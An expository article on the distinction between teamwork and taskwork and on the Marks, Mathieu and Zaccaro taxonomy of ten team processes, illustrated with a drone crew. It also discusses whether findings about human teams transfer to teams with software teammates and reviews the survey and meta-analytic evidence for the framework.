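# Teamwork and taskwork: the Marks framework and its application to artificial teammates

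## What taskwork and teamwork are

Psychologists divide a team's work into taskwork and teamwork. Taskwork is the job itself, such as steering the ship or reading the sonar. Teamwork is what the members do with one another to make their separate parts of the job fit together, such as agreeing on a plan, passing on information or helping a colleague who has fallen behind. The distinction grew out of military training research in the 1980s. The standard account is a 2001 article by Michelle Marks, John Mathieu and Stephen Zaccaro, which divides teamwork into ten processes. Engineers now put software agents and robots on teams, and it is an open question how much of this research on human teams applies to such teams.

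### Teams, inputs and outcomes

A team is narrower than a group. Morgan, Glickman and colleagues defined it in a 1986 report for the US Navy, and later authors have repeated their definition with small changes. As Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1992) quote it in *Games teams play*, the members of a team "interact dynamically, interdependently and adaptively" to reach objectives that they share and value. Interdependence is the main feature that separates teams from other groups. Ten telephone salespeople with a joint monthly target have a common goal, yet each can make calls without knowing what the others are doing. A surgeon, by contrast, cannot start until the anaesthetist has put the patient under. Bowers and colleagues give the lack of interdependence as a reason to set aside much of the older laboratory research on small groups, in which participants typically did similar tasks side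 by side. Paris, Salas and Cannon-Bowers (2000), in *Teamwork in multi-person systems*, use a fuller version of the definition, in which each member also has a specific role and membership lasts for a limited time.

Paris and colleagues report that most theories of how teams succeed or fail follow an input-process-outcome model (some authors write "output"). Inputs are what the team starts with, such as its members' skills, its equipment, its size and the organisation around it. Processes are what the members do. Outcomes are the results, chiefly the product, though many authors also count the members' satisfaction. The model mainly claims that inputs affect outcomes through processes, so two crews with equal skills and identical equipment can get very different results. Some versions add feedback, because the result of one job changes what the team brings to the next. The outcome alone is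 a poor guide to how well a team worked. Paris and colleagues note that flawed processes sometimes lead to success anyway, and they advise measuring both processes and outcomes.

Teamwork and taskwork both belong to the middle term of this model. To separate them, Marks and colleagues adopted Bowers, Braun and Morgan's (1997) definition of taskwork as "a team's interactions with tasks, tools, machines, and systems". Taskwork is what a team does, and teamwork is how its members do it with each other. We can tell which one a member is engaged in by whether they are dealing with a thing or a teammate at the time.

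Other authors define the terms slightly differently. Paris and colleagues describe taskwork as the behaviour that belongs to one member's position, which makes it individual by definition. This usually classifies behaviour the same way as the 1997 definition, but not always. Two people who lift a heavy shell into a gun together are both handling equipment, so the lifting is taskwork under the 1997 definition, even though neither could do it alone. Salas, Sims and Burke (2005), in *Is there a "Big Five" in Teamwork?*, keep the 1997 wording for taskwork but extend teamwork to members' thoughts and feelings as well as their actions. Marks and colleagues restrict team processes to acts, and put trust and cohesion in a separate category. The narrower usage has an advantage when one of the members is a machine, because researchers can log what a machine does without first deciding whether it feels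 anything.

### The problem the distinction solved

The first serious studies of team processes date from the 1950s and 1960s and dealt largely with military teams. According to Paris and colleagues, much of the impetus for team research came from highly visible failures, particularly aircraft and military accidents. These failures were puzzling because the people involved often knew their jobs. Bowers and colleagues cite a 1979 NASA volume suggesting that most modern aircraft accidents came from inefficient crew processes rather than faulty equipment. They add that organisations had apparently assumed that teamwork happens by itself when people have to work together. Researchers in the field sum up this mistake with the slogan "a team of experts does not make an expert team", which Bisbey et al. repeat.

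The Navy responded with a research programme, which began in April 1985 at Old Dominion University in Norfolk, Virginia, together with the Naval Training Systems Center. The 1986 report by Morgan, Glickman and colleagues came from the first stage, in which the researchers observed naval gunfire crews during a week of training. They identified seven kinds of teamwork skill, including communication, coordination, adaptability, and both giving and accepting criticism.

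Glickman and Zimmer (1989) summed up the programme in *Team Evolution and Maturation*. In their model, a crew develops along two tracks, taskwork and teamwork, which converge when the crew is mature. They therefore criticised Navy training for concentrating on taskwork and largely neglecting teamwork. A crew could go to sea with members who were all competent at their consoles but had not practised passing the right information to the right person.

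The evidence came from three training schools. At the gunfire school, the researchers followed 13 teams from ships' combat information centres, the compartments where sailors collect sensor reports and direct the response. Instructors and team members filled in forms after each session. Glickman and Zimmer found separate taskwork and teamwork factors in these data early in the course, and the factors converged towards the end. They then studied 11 anti-submarine teams and 31 teams at a guided missiles school. Training at the missiles school lasted only half a day, so they could measure each team only once and asked instructors to rate it on just two items. The taskwork item covered knowing the tasks and performing them effectively and efficiently. The teamwork item covered understanding how the positions relate to each other and getting information to the right people.

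In later work by some of the same researchers, *An Analysis Of Team Evolution And Maturation*, Morgan, Salas and Glickman (1993) could distinguish task-related from team-related activities in the middle phases of training but not at the beginning or the end. This conflicts with the 1989 account of the early phase, although in both accounts the distinction fades as training finishes. Perhaps practised crews fold their teamwork into the job, so that a single remark or well-timed action serves both purposes. The samples were small and the measures relied heavily on instructors' judgement, so the Navy data support a useful distinction more than a sharp one.

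The programme also tried to change teamwork directly. In one pilot study, instructors recorded how often members took opportunities to back each other up with suggestions and corrections. They posted each member's percentage for the whole team to see in three anti-submarine teams, but not in four others. Members of the teams with posted percentages backed each other up more consistently, and backup correlated with performance across the teams. With seven teams, this is suggestive at best, and the correlation does not establish that the extra backup improved performance. McIntyre, who co-wrote the study, published an influential account of teamwork with Salas in 1995. Salas and colleagues draw on it for backup, watching teammates' work for mistakes, and closed-loop communication, in which the receiver acknowledges a message and the sender checks that it arrived as intended.

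Bowers and colleagues held that taskwork differs greatly from job to job, whereas similar teamwork turns up across many jobs. They therefore thought it reasonable to study aircrews with a cheap computer game. One participant used the joystick to steer the helicopter into position, and the other used the keyboard to select the weapon. The researchers reported that the amount of coordination in a crew predicted how well it did. If teamwork really is this general, lessons from one kind of team should be useful to another. But the studies behind the claim varied the task and always used human members, so they did not test whether it extends to machines.

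### A drone crew

Suppose a crew of three photographs targets from a drone, working at separate consoles on the ground and talking over headsets. The pilot controls heading, speed and altitude. The navigator plans the route and knows the restrictions along it, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. They depend on one another. For example, a given camera setting works only within a certain range of altitudes. The photographer knows the range, but only the pilot can put the aircraft there. Cooke et al. analysed communication in simulated drone crews and how it related to the crews' performance.

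Some of what the crew does is clearly taskwork:

- The pilot levels the drone at a new altitude.
- The navigator enters the next waypoint.
- The photographer adjusts the focus and takes the picture.
- The pilot restarts a frozen display.

Other acts are clearly teamwork:

- Before take-off the three agree on the order of the targets and on what to drop if time runs short.
- The photographer tells the pilot which altitude the next picture needs before the pilot has to ask.
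- The pilot sees that the navigator has missed a speed restriction and points it out.
- After a wasted pass over a target, the navigator stops the other two from arguing about whose fault it was.

Marks and colleagues count monitoring a system as teamwork when it serves the team's mission, although interacting with a system would otherwise be taskwork. For example, the navigator checks the fuel reading, finds it lower than planned and strikes the last target off the list. The navigator reads the gauge for the whole crew, and the result changes what the other two will do next. An observer who sees only a glance at the dial cannot tell whether it is teamwork, because that depends on what the reading is for. Marks and colleagues admit that the distinction is not always clear in practice.

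### When one member is a machine

Suppose software now flies the drone, while the navigator and the photographer are still human. The crew may now be a human-machine team, which is a team with at least one human and at least one artificial teammate. (Such teams are also called human-autonomy, human-agent or human-AI teams.) An artificial teammate is a software agent or robot that has its own role in the team and does work that other members depend on. Software fits this description if it takes over the pilot's position, receives the photographer's requests and works out how to reconcile them with the navigator's restrictions. A function that holds the altitude steady when a human pilot switches it on is part of the pilot's equipment, so it is not a teammate.

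Much of the literature draws the same boundary by contrasting automation with autonomy. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe automation as technology that does a narrow, well-defined job programmed in advance and is no use outside it. Autonomy can make decisions without human control, respond to situations its designers did not plan for, and direct its own actions to some degree. In their example, a fighter pilot relies on an autopilot without a second thought but would balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases. Lyons and colleagues think the difference is that the pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, but has to believe that a wingman will help when needed.

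The example is persuasive about how people feel, but it does not provide a clear test of what counts as a teammate. Lyons and colleagues argue that the difference between automation and autonomy depends on human perception, because both are algorithms underneath. They also mention a warehouse cart that might choose its own goals and steer around people but has no apparent social relationship with them, and Paro, a robotic baby seal that people respond to warmly although it has little or no autonomy. Few people would call either one a teammate. An outside observer can more easily establish role and dependence, by asking which position on the crew would be unfilled without the software and who would then be unable to continue their work.

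The definition of taskwork includes interactions with "machines". Read literally, this makes the photographer's request for a lower altitude taskwork when software is flying the drone, although the same request to a human pilot is teamwork. Calling the request to the software teamwork presupposes that a machine can be a team member, which some researchers dispute.

### Three questions about transfer

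After reviewing research on human teams, Lyons and colleagues conclude that its lessons "will likely apply" to human-autonomy teams too. This is an expectation, not yet a finding, and it combines three claims, some of which could be true while others are false: that the vocabulary of human teamwork fits mixed teams, that the measures work for them, and that the causal findings hold.

The vocabulary fits if people can sort what the drone crew does into taskwork and teamwork without forcing it. Some cases look easy. When the software pilot reports a change of altitude that the photographer needs to know about, calling that coordination seems harmless. It is much less clear what the photographer would be doing if they tried to motivate the software.

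Measures of teamwork can fail for artificial teammates even where the framework's terms apply to them. Researchers usually assess teamwork by giving members questionnaires or by having observers count and rate acts, as the Navy's instructors did. If only the humans fill in the questionnaire, the drone crew's score reflects the answers of two of its three members. Counts of acts are also harder to interpret when a teammate is software. A human pilot's acknowledgement of a message is some evidence that the pilot has understood it. But a programmer can make software acknowledge every message, whether or not the message changes what the software does next, so a high count of its acknowledgements would not be evidence of understanding.

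Lyons and colleagues cite research in which teams whose members offered information unasked generally performed better than other teams. Even if that description fits the software pilot and observers can count such offers reliably, a more forthcoming software pilot might not get the crew better photographs. The navigator might ignore its messages, or they might interrupt the photographer at bad moments. Finding out takes an experiment on mixed crews. A causal finding like this one can carry over only if its measure still means the same thing, and the measure in turn needs a concept that applies. But the concept can apply even if the measure and the causal finding do not carry over, so an argument that software can "coordinate" does not show that more coordination from it would help.

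## The framework of Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro

*A Temporally Based Framework and Taxonomy of Team Processes* (Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro, 2001) defines team process and describes how teams alternate between planning and working. Whether the vocabulary of human teamwork fits a crew with a software pilot depends on how its terms are defined.

The article is conceptual and has no data. Marks and colleagues drew on earlier lists of team behaviour and left it to others to develop measures based on the framework. *The Development and Construct Validity of a Team Processes Survey Measure* (Mathieu, Luciano and colleagues, 2020) reports that the article had more than 2,600 Google Scholar citations by January 2018. This shows that the framework is popular, but not that it is right. Some of the article consists of definitions, which readers can judge only by whether they draw useful distinctions.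 Other parts make claims about real teams, chiefly that they alternate between planning and working and that the ten processes fall into three groups. Later survey studies have tested the grouping.

### The definition, clause by clause

Marks and colleagues define team process as "members' interdependent acts that convert inputs to outcomes". These acts can be cognitive, verbal or behavioural, and they must serve to organise the taskwork so that the team reaches its collective goals.

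An act is interdependent when someone else's work depends on it, so the opening phrase excludes what members do purely for themselves. A photographer who practises camera settings at home will probably make the crew better, but nobody else's next step depends on the practice. The word "acts" excludes even more, such as a member's skill, personality or mood, which may strongly affect how the crew works together but are not things the member does.

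The phrase about inputs and outcomes excludes from team processes what the crew starts with, such as the pilot's flying hours, and what it ends up with, such as usable photographs. Acts that convert inputs to outcomes badly still count, so a crew that agrees on a bad route has still planned. The definition has to include such acts because, if only successful ones counted, the claim that good processes lead to good results would be true by definition and no experiment could test it.

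The list of cognitive, verbal and behavioural activities serves mostly to make the definition broad. It includes talk and silent action, such as slowing the drone because the photographer looks busy. More surprisingly, it also includes thought. A navigator who privately works out whether the crew can still reach the last target is doing teamwork if the answer is for the crew's use. Feeling is not on the list. Including thought makes teamwork harder to study, because observers cannot see thought and have to infer it from what the navigator does next.

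The definition covers only acts that organise taskwork, so it excludes the taskwork itself and most sociable talk. Two crew members who chat about football between targets are interacting, and they may like each other better afterwards, but their chat is a team process only if it serves the work, for instance if one is trying to calm the other before a difficult approach.

The last requirement is a collective goal. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) describe the laboratory version of the drone task in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*. After each mission, crew members see the team score and everyone's individual score. In one experiment, the researchers promised each member of the best crew $100, which gave the crews a reason to care about the team score. Suppose a pilot persuades the navigator to choose an easier route just to improve the pilot's own score. The persuasion is interdependent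 and concerns the taskwork, but it falls outside the definition because its goal is private.

### States that come out of teamwork

Researchers had often listed cohesion, collective efficacy and situational awareness among team processes. Marks and colleagues reclassified them as emergent states, which are properties of a team that change with its circumstances and with what its members do. The UCSD Department of Psychiatry's *Definitions of Team Constructs*, a glossary for team researchers, divides such states into affective and cognitive ones. Its affective states include cohesion, the bond that keeps members committed to one another and to the mission, and team efficacy, the belief that the team can do the job. Situational awareness is cognitive and consists of noticing what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next.

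None of these is something that members do to organise their work. A crew can be confident without anyone doing anything. If researchers put confidence and coordination on the same list, they will find it hard to work out what causes what. For example, a navigator might encourage the others after a bad mission, after which they become more confident and the next set of photographs is better. The encouragement is an act and the confidence is one of its effects, which may in turn change how the crew flies. A researcher whose questionnaire mixes the two cannot tell whether the encouragement had any effect.

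Mathieu and colleagues found that existing scales for interpersonal processes tended to measure members' states rather than how members managed them. Their example is a 1997 scale of work group confidence, which measures how confident members are. To measure the process, a questionnaire would need questions about what members do to make each other confident.

The states are called "emergent" because they arise from the team's interactions. In the drone task described in *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* (Bibyk, Blaha and Myers, 2021), the navigator may type "s 200-500 a 1000-2000 r 5", which teammates read as a speed between 200 and 500 knots, an altitude between 1,000 and 2,000 feet, and an effective radius of five nautical miles. Sending the message is an act, while the shared understanding that lets teammates read it is a state. When crews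 could phrase their messages as they liked, each tended to settle on one order for the three limits. The order differed between crews, which suggests that the habit grew out of each crew's own exchanges. The paper also cites an older experiment in which one person described odd-looking pictures so that another could put them in order. People who overheard the whole conversation but could not join in did worse at the ordering than those who took part.

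Cooke and colleagues do not accept the split between states and processes for cognition. In their theory of interactive team cognition, a team's communication and coordination are its cognition, rather than a means of producing it. They therefore measure a team's situational awareness by whether the members who need to notice a change do so in time and correct for it. Under the 2001 framework, this would be a measure of monitoring and coordination. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters when comparing studies, because two researchers may both report on situational awareness when one has asked members what they know and the other has watched what they did.

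Conflict is also hard to classify. The UCSD Department of Psychiatry lists it among the processes, but the definition it quotes is about one party's perception that another is opposing or harming its interests. Such a perception looks more like a state, though managing the conflict is clearly a process.

### Episodes and phases

Marks and colleagues divide a team's work into performance episodes, distinguishable periods in which performance builds up and feedback becomes available. A mission in the drone task is an unusually clear example. It lasts 40 minutes, or less if the crew thinks it has finished, and then the scores appear on the members' screens next to the average of earlier crews.

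An episode has two kinds of phase. In a transition phase, the team mainly evaluates what it has done and plans what to do next. In an action phase, it does the work that leads directly to the goal. The phases alternate because each provides what the next one uses. The crew flies according to its plan, and its score then gives it something to evaluate. Mathieu and colleagues point out that a new team can only plan in its first transition phase, because it has no earlier work to review.

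The accounts differ slightly on where an episode begins. Marks and colleagues include both kinds of phase in an episode, while Mathieu and colleagues use the word only for the period of taskwork and place planning before or between episodes. The choice does not change what counts as planning, but it affects whether a researcher counts a ten-minute briefing as part of the second mission or of the gap before it. The worked example below counts the briefing as part of the mission.

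Long episodes contain shorter ones. Mathieu and colleagues give two examples, quarterly goals that depend on weekly ones and a patient's care that includes individual surgeries. In the drone task, each target is a small episode. The navigator tells the pilot about the target, the pilot and the photographer negotiate the altitude and speed, and the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good. Cooke and colleagues call this sequence information, negotiation and feedback. A normal mission had 11 or 12 targets, so a crew that reached all of them would complete a small episode about every three and a half minutes. The mission was one of five in a session that lasted most of a day.

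Episodes also overlap. A team may be in the action phase of one task and the transition phase of another, as when the photographer shoots one target while the navigator plans the approach to the next. An observer therefore cannot always identify the phase from the time alone, and in a crew with divided roles, different members may be in different phases.

Mathieu and colleagues add that any process may occur at any time, and that the alternation is only a natural rhythm. This is surely realistic, but it makes the framework harder to refute, because finding some planning during a bout of work would not count against it. Researchers can still test whether teams do more of their evaluating and planning between bouts of work than during them.

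### The ten processes

Marks and colleagues sort the ten processes by when they mainly occur. Three occur in transition phases, four in action phases, and the other three, the interpersonal processes, in both.

| Process | When | What the members do |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | Transition | Work out what the team's main tasks are, what conditions it will face and what resources it has |
| Goal specification | Transition | Identify goals and subgoals and rank them |
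| Strategy formulation and planning | Transition | Develop a course of action and backup plans, and adjust them when conditions change |
| Monitoring progress toward goals | Action | Track how far the team has got and what remains, and tell the others |
| Systems monitoring | Action | Track the team's resources and the conditions around it |
| Team monitoring and backup | Action | Notice when teammates need help with their tasks, and give it |
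| Coordination | Action | Arrange the order and timing of actions that depend on one another |
| Conflict management | Throughout | Head off disagreements, and work through those that arise |
| Motivation and confidence building | Throughout | Build up the team's confidence, its motivation and its commitment to the task |
| Affect management | Throughout | Regulate emotions such as frustration and excitement |

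Three of the action processes are forms of monitoring, and they differ in what the members watch. Counting the pictures still to take is monitoring progress. Checking the fuel and looking out for a storm are both systems monitoring, which covers the team's own resources and its environment. Noticing that the pilot has fallen behind is team monitoring.

Some of the processes act on emergent states. Trying to strengthen cohesion, for example, is a process, although cohesion itself is an emergent state. The definitions that the UCSD Department of Psychiatry quotes from the 2001 article mention task-based cohesion under motivation and confidence building, and social cohesion under affect management.

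#### Three kinds of planning

Strategy formulation and planning covers three activities. In deliberate planning, the team chooses its main course of action. In contingency planning, it decides in advance what to do if something goes wrong. In reactive adjustment, it changes the plan because conditions have changed. This last kind of planning takes place during the action phase, so it is an exception to the division by phase.

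DeChurch and Haas (2008), in *Examining Team Planning Through An Episodic Lens*, compared deliberate planning, contingency planning and reactive adjustment in 38 teams that played a scavenger hunt game. They randomly assigned some teams to receive an instruction to plan beforehand and used the rest as controls. The instruction increased only deliberate planning, which had the weakest relation to team effectiveness. Reactive adjustment had the strongest relation, followed by contingency planning.

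This result suggests that telling a team to plan is not enough. However, only the instruction was randomly assigned. Each team decided how much to adjust, so capable teams may have been better at both adjusting and scavenger hunts. A scavenger hunt may also reward improvisation more than a job in which the conditions are known in advance. A drone crew with a fixed list of targets and few surprises might benefit more from its deliberate plan.

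#### Three forms of backup

Backup can mean coaching a teammate, assisting with the task or taking it over. A navigator coaches the pilot by reminding them that the drone needs time to settle at a new altitude. When the pilot has several adjustments to make at once, the photographer can assist by reading out the required values one by one, or take over by making one of the adjustments for the pilot.

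Coaching a teammate requires knowing what they ought to do, but taking over requires being able to do it and having access to the controls. Bibyk and colleagues report that each member of a laboratory drone crew had two monitors, which showed information specific to that role together with the drone's heading, speed and altitude. Everyone could therefore see if the drone was at the wrong altitude, but they may not have been able to do more than speak up. A low count of takeovers in such a crew may reflect the design of the consoles rather than unwillingness to help.

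#### Conflict, motivation and emotion

In pre-emptive conflict management, a team sets up conditions that prevent or limit conflict, such as an agreement that the photographer makes the final decision on altitude. In reactive conflict management, the team works through a disagreement that has already started, whether about the task or the people.

Motivation and confidence building is about whether members want to do the work and believe they can, while affect management is about their emotions as they do it. The two overlap in practice. A joke after a missed picture might cheer the photographer up and also make the next attempt seem possible, and an observer would have to decide whether to record it as one, the other or both.

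### One mission of the drone crew

The following mission is invented, but the task and most of the difficulties come from the laboratory version that Cooke and colleagues and Bibyk and colleagues describe. The crew has just finished its first mission, and the score on the screen is below the average of earlier crews.

The three talk about what went wrong and agree that they lost most of their points by missing targets. The navigator looks at the next mission and tells the others that it has twelve targets in 40 minutes, several with narrow altitude limits (mission analysis). They decide that good pictures matter most and that they will accept an occasional console warning to get them (goal specification). The navigator proposes a route, the others accept it, and they agree to skip the most distant target if they are badly behind at the halfway point (strategy formulation and planning, both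 deliberate and contingency).

During the first mission, the pilot and the navigator argued about how best to pass on the limits for each target. To avoid another argument, the crew agrees on a fixed order before take-off: speed, altitude, radius. This is an example of pre-emptive conflict management. The transition phase ends when the drone takes off.

On the way to the third target, the navigator sends the limits early. The pilot and the photographer agree on 1,500 feet. The pilot levels out before the drone comes within the effective radius, because the photographer cannot take a good picture while the speed or altitude is changing. The photographer takes the picture and tells the others that it is good (coordination). After twenty minutes, the navigator counts five pictures and reports that the crew is one picture behind schedule (monitoring progress toward goals). The pilot checks the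 fuel and tells the others that there is enough for the planned route but little to spare (systems monitoring).

Then a new target comes in. The experimenters added targets during some missions to see how crews would cope. Being one picture short is not serious enough to trigger the backup plan, but the crew has neither the time nor the fuel for an extra target, so it drops the most distant one (reactive adjustment). The navigator is absorbed in redrawing the route and forgets that the pilot is waiting for the next set of limits. The photographer notices and reminds the navigator to send them (team monitoring and backup, in the form of coaching).

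The limits arrive late, the drone is still climbing when it passes the target, and the picture is useless. The photographer is furious. The pilot says calmly that these things happen and suggests everyone take a breath before the second pass (affect management). The second pass works. With three targets to go, the navigator points out that the crew already has more good pictures than it got in the whole first mission, and says they can get the rest (motivation and confidence building). Time runs out, a new score appears, and the crew begins to discuss it.

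Cooke and colleagues recorded what crews said in this task with their own checklist, which divides the conversation differently. It groups praise, acknowledging a message and prompting a teammate to pass on information as positive communication. The 2001 framework separates these into confidence building, coordination and backup, so a researcher using it can tell when a crew is good at encouragement but poor at helping. However, the checklist has separate headings for unclear messages and repeated requests. The framework has no process for these, so a researcher would probably have to treat them as signs of poor coordination.

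Some remarks could fit more than one of the ten processes. For example, the checklist lists "I am at 2500 feet now" as a status update. This could be coordination if it helps the photographer time a picture, or closer to monitoring if it reports how the climb is going. Observers need shared rules for such cases before they start counting.

### Choosing what to measure

Few researchers measure all ten processes. Mathieu and colleagues searched a set of journals for articles that cited the framework and reviewed 297 of them. They found only 29 studies that had measured one or more of the processes, 23 of which used questionnaires filled in by team members. Most of the citing articles therefore used the framework to discuss teams without measuring its processes.

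Mathieu and colleagues advise matching the level of detail to the research question. A researcher studying whether well-functioning crews get better photographs can use one overall score. Someone who thinks planning is the weak point needs a separate score for transition processes, and someone testing a course in giving backup should measure backup on its own. Mathieu and colleagues do not consider any of these levels best in general. They wrote their questionnaire in versions of 50, 30 and 10 questions, and they encourage researchers to combine it with other kinds of measure.

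The same reasoning applies to outcomes. If the outcome is the number of pictures that a crew spoiled by arriving at the wrong altitude, coordination is the obvious process to measure. Conflict management might show no relation to that number but still matter a great deal to whether the three are willing to fly together again. Timing also matters, because members can describe their planning best just after the briefing, before they know how the mission went. A crew that has already seen a good score may remember its planning as better than it was. Measuring repeatedly also lets the researcher follow how the processes change from one episode to the next.

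Counting messages is easy, but it does not measure team processes very well. In an experiment with 20 all-human crews, Cooke and colleagues found a correlation of −0.34 between the number of messages and performance, so crews that sent more messages tended to do slightly worse. With so few crews, this could easily be chance, or crews in difficulty may have had more to discuss. Observers also rated whether the right information reached the right member in good time and without needless repetition, and these ratings correlated positively with performance. Cooke and colleagues call them team process ratings, but they essentially measure coordination, which is only one of the ten processes covered by the 2001 definition.

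### Comparison with the "Big Five"

In 2005, Salas and colleagues published a shorter list, meant to be practical enough for people who develop and manage teams. They reviewed 20 years of literature, found more than 138 models of team effectiveness, and then focused on just over 20 sources that examined specific processes in interdependent tasks. From these they kept the themes that came up most often and seemed to affect performance most. They also looked for things that training or other interventions could improve.

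The result was five components:

- team leadership
- mutual performance monitoring, or watching teammates' work for mistakes and lapses
- backup behaviour
- adaptability
- team orientation, which is a tendency to take teammates' behaviour into account and to put the team's goals above one's own

Salas and colleagues add three coordinating mechanisms that support the five: mutual trust, closed-loop communication and shared mental models, which are a common understanding of the task and of how members will work together.

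The lists overlap considerably. Adaptability is close to reactive adjustment, and both lists include backup. Marks and colleagues treat monitoring teammates and backing them up as one process, while Salas and colleagues treat them as two, which makes it easier to describe a crew whose members see each other's mistakes but do nothing about them.

The main difference is that all ten of the 2001 processes are acts, while the Big Five and their supporting mechanisms also include an attitude (team orientation) and emergent states (trust and shared mental models). Salas and colleagues also define several components as abilities, and a crew can have the ability to give backup without ever using it. Salas and colleagues include states because they affect how people interpret acts. Members who do not trust each other, for example, may think a teammate who monitors them is keeping tabs on them. The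 2001 framework can accommodate this by treating trust as a state that influences a process, without adding it to the list of processes.

Salas and colleagues complain that earlier models, including one by Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro, do not specify exactly what teamwork is. This seems unfair to the 2001 article, which has a definition and a list of ten processes. A better criticism would be that the list is not ranked by importance, so an instructor with only one afternoon cannot tell which processes to train. Salas and colleagues try to answer that question with the Big Five. But how often a theme comes up in the literature is only a rough guide to its importance, since researchers may write most about what they find easiest to study.

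The Big Five include leadership, which is not one of the ten processes. Salas and colleagues describe a leader who builds the team's shared understanding, monitors its surroundings and sets expectations for members' behavior. Much of this work also appears among the ten processes, but there any member can do it. An observer could score a drone crew with no captain on all ten processes, but would have to decide who, if anyone, was leading the crew before using the Big Five.

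## What surveys and meta-analyses of human teams show

We need to know how firm the findings about teamwork are for all-human crews before we can say which apply to a crew with a software pilot. There is good evidence that teams with better teamwork tend to perform better, and that teamwork training improves performance. There is much less evidence about which of the ten processes matters most, because teams that score well on one usually score well on the others.

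### Pooling older studies

LePine, Piccolo and colleagues (2008) tested the framework in *A meta-analysis of teamwork processes*, which combined the results of many existing studies into overall estimates. Few of the original researchers had designed their measures around the 2001 list, so LePine and colleagues sorted the measures into the framework's categories themselves. Some measures don't fit neatly. Mathieu and colleagues give the example of a 1993 scale of group task strategy, which is close to strategy formulation and planning but also covers how imaginative the strategy is.

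In the pooled results, teams with better teamwork performed better and had more satisfied members. These relationships were about equally strong for transition, action and interpersonal processes, and for narrow and broad measures. The link with performance depended somewhat on team size and on how interdependent the task was. Teamwork also correlated with cohesion and with potency, the members' shared belief that their team can be effective. The correlations were between 0.53 and 0.61 for cohesion and between 0.63 and 0.70 for potency, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

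Correlations of this size fit the claim that members' actions produce states such as cohesion. They would also appear if cohesive teams found it easier to work together, or if people who liked their team rated it highly on every question. The pooled studies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

LePine and colleagues also examined how the processes related to one another, and found a pattern consistent with three categories under one general quality of teamwork. But they warned that few studies had measured several of the narrow processes together, and urged researchers to show that these processes are distinct before studying them separately. Mathieu and colleagues object that each correlation in the combined table came from a different set of studies with a different number of teams, which the usual statistical tests are not designed to handle. LePine and Mathieu worked on both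 papers, so the 2020 questionnaire was partly an attempt to fix weaknesses in their own earlier evidence.

### Fifty questions about "our team"

John Mathieu and Michelle Marks each drafted questions from the 2001 definitions and then merged their drafts into a set of 50, five for each process. Every question begins "To what extent does our team actively work to", and members answer on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a very great extent). One planning question is about preparing "if-then" plans for uncertain situations, and one coordination question is about having work ready when others need it.

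To check that the questions matched the definitions, Mathieu and colleagues gave team researchers the definitions and the questions, in random order, and asked them to sort each question into one of the ten processes. They kept the answers of 75 judges, about half of them professors and half doctoral students. On average, 78% of the judges put a question in the intended process, and 92% put it in the intended category. Guessing would have produced about 10% and 33%.

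Experts can therefore tell most of the processes apart in written questions, but some less reliably than others. On average, judges classified questions about monitoring progress correctly 92% of the time, but those about team monitoring and backup only 61% of the time. Only a third of the judges assigned "Develop standards for acceptable team member performance" to team monitoring and backup, and more assigned it to goal specification. Many also mistook an affect management question about sharing "a sense of togetherness and cohesion" for one about confidence building. That question also comes close to asking about a state rather than a process, which is the fault that Mathieu and colleagues found in older scales.

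Unlike the judges, a supermarket worker who fills in the survey has no page of definitions to consult, and may not think of planning and monitoring as separate activities. We need data from teams to find out whether members' answers show the same divisions.

### Testing three categories against one

Mathieu and colleagues assembled ten samples with 714 teams and almost 3,500 members. Most of the teams, 491, came from university classrooms and laboratories. The workplace teams included supermarket staff in the Baltic region and the north-eastern United States, aviation production workers, and business teams spread around the world. Members of some samples had answered only 30 of the 50 questions, so the test on all 714 teams used those 30.

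The test was a confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a proposed grouping of questions matches the way teams answer them. Suppose a hundred crews answer three questions about planning and three about helping. If crews that score high on one planning question usually score high on the other two, but their planning scores barely predict their helping scores, the answers suggest two underlying qualities. If crews that score high on any question score high on all six, one quality is enough to explain the answers. The researcher specifies the grouping in advance, and a program calculates the correlations that grouping would produce. The closer these are to the actual correlations, the better the grouping fits.

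Mathieu and colleagues compared several ways of grouping the 30 questions, using an index of fit where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is the usual minimum. Treating all the questions as measures of a single quality scored 0.634. Ten processes under one general heading scored 0.865, and ten processes in three categories scored 0.905, just above the minimum. Ten processes with no categories above them fitted best, at 0.925, but that arrangement needs more separate estimates, and Mathieu and colleagues consider the three categories a simpler description. In the 507 teams that answered all 50 questions, the three-category arrangement scored only 0.869, although it was acceptable on a second measure of fit.

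The factor analysis also produces an estimate of how closely the categories go together once random error in the answers is removed.

| Sample | Transition and action | Transition and interpersonal | Action and interpersonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 workplace teams, 50 questions | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 379 classroom and laboratory teams, 50 questions | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 95 workplace teams, 30 questions | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
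| 112 laboratory teams, 30 questions | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| All 714 teams, 30 questions | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Older studies pooled by LePine and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

### What a correlation of 0.97 means

A correlation of 0.97 between action and interpersonal processes means that the two categories share about 94% of their variation. A team's true scores on coordination, monitoring and backup would therefore predict almost exactly its true scores on managing conflict, motivation and emotion. Three categories fit the data better than one, but that does not settle whether action and interpersonal processes are distinct, because separating transition processes from the other two would improve the fit by itself.

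Such a high correlation makes claims about separate effects hard to test. Suppose a researcher wants to show that coordination improves a drone crew's photographs while conflict management makes no difference. The researcher would need crews that are good at one and poor at the other, and at a correlation of 0.97 there are hardly any. Estimating each effect as precisely as if the two were unrelated would take more than fifteen times as many crews. Measures that rise and fall together will also have similar correlations with anything else, so it is unsurprising that LePine and colleagues found similar links with performance for all three categories.

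Teamwork may really be this unified. A crew that has stopped arguing probably coordinates more easily, and a good captain may both reduce conflict and improve coordination. Or members may answer every question from a general impression of their team, in which case much of the correlation comes from the questionnaire.

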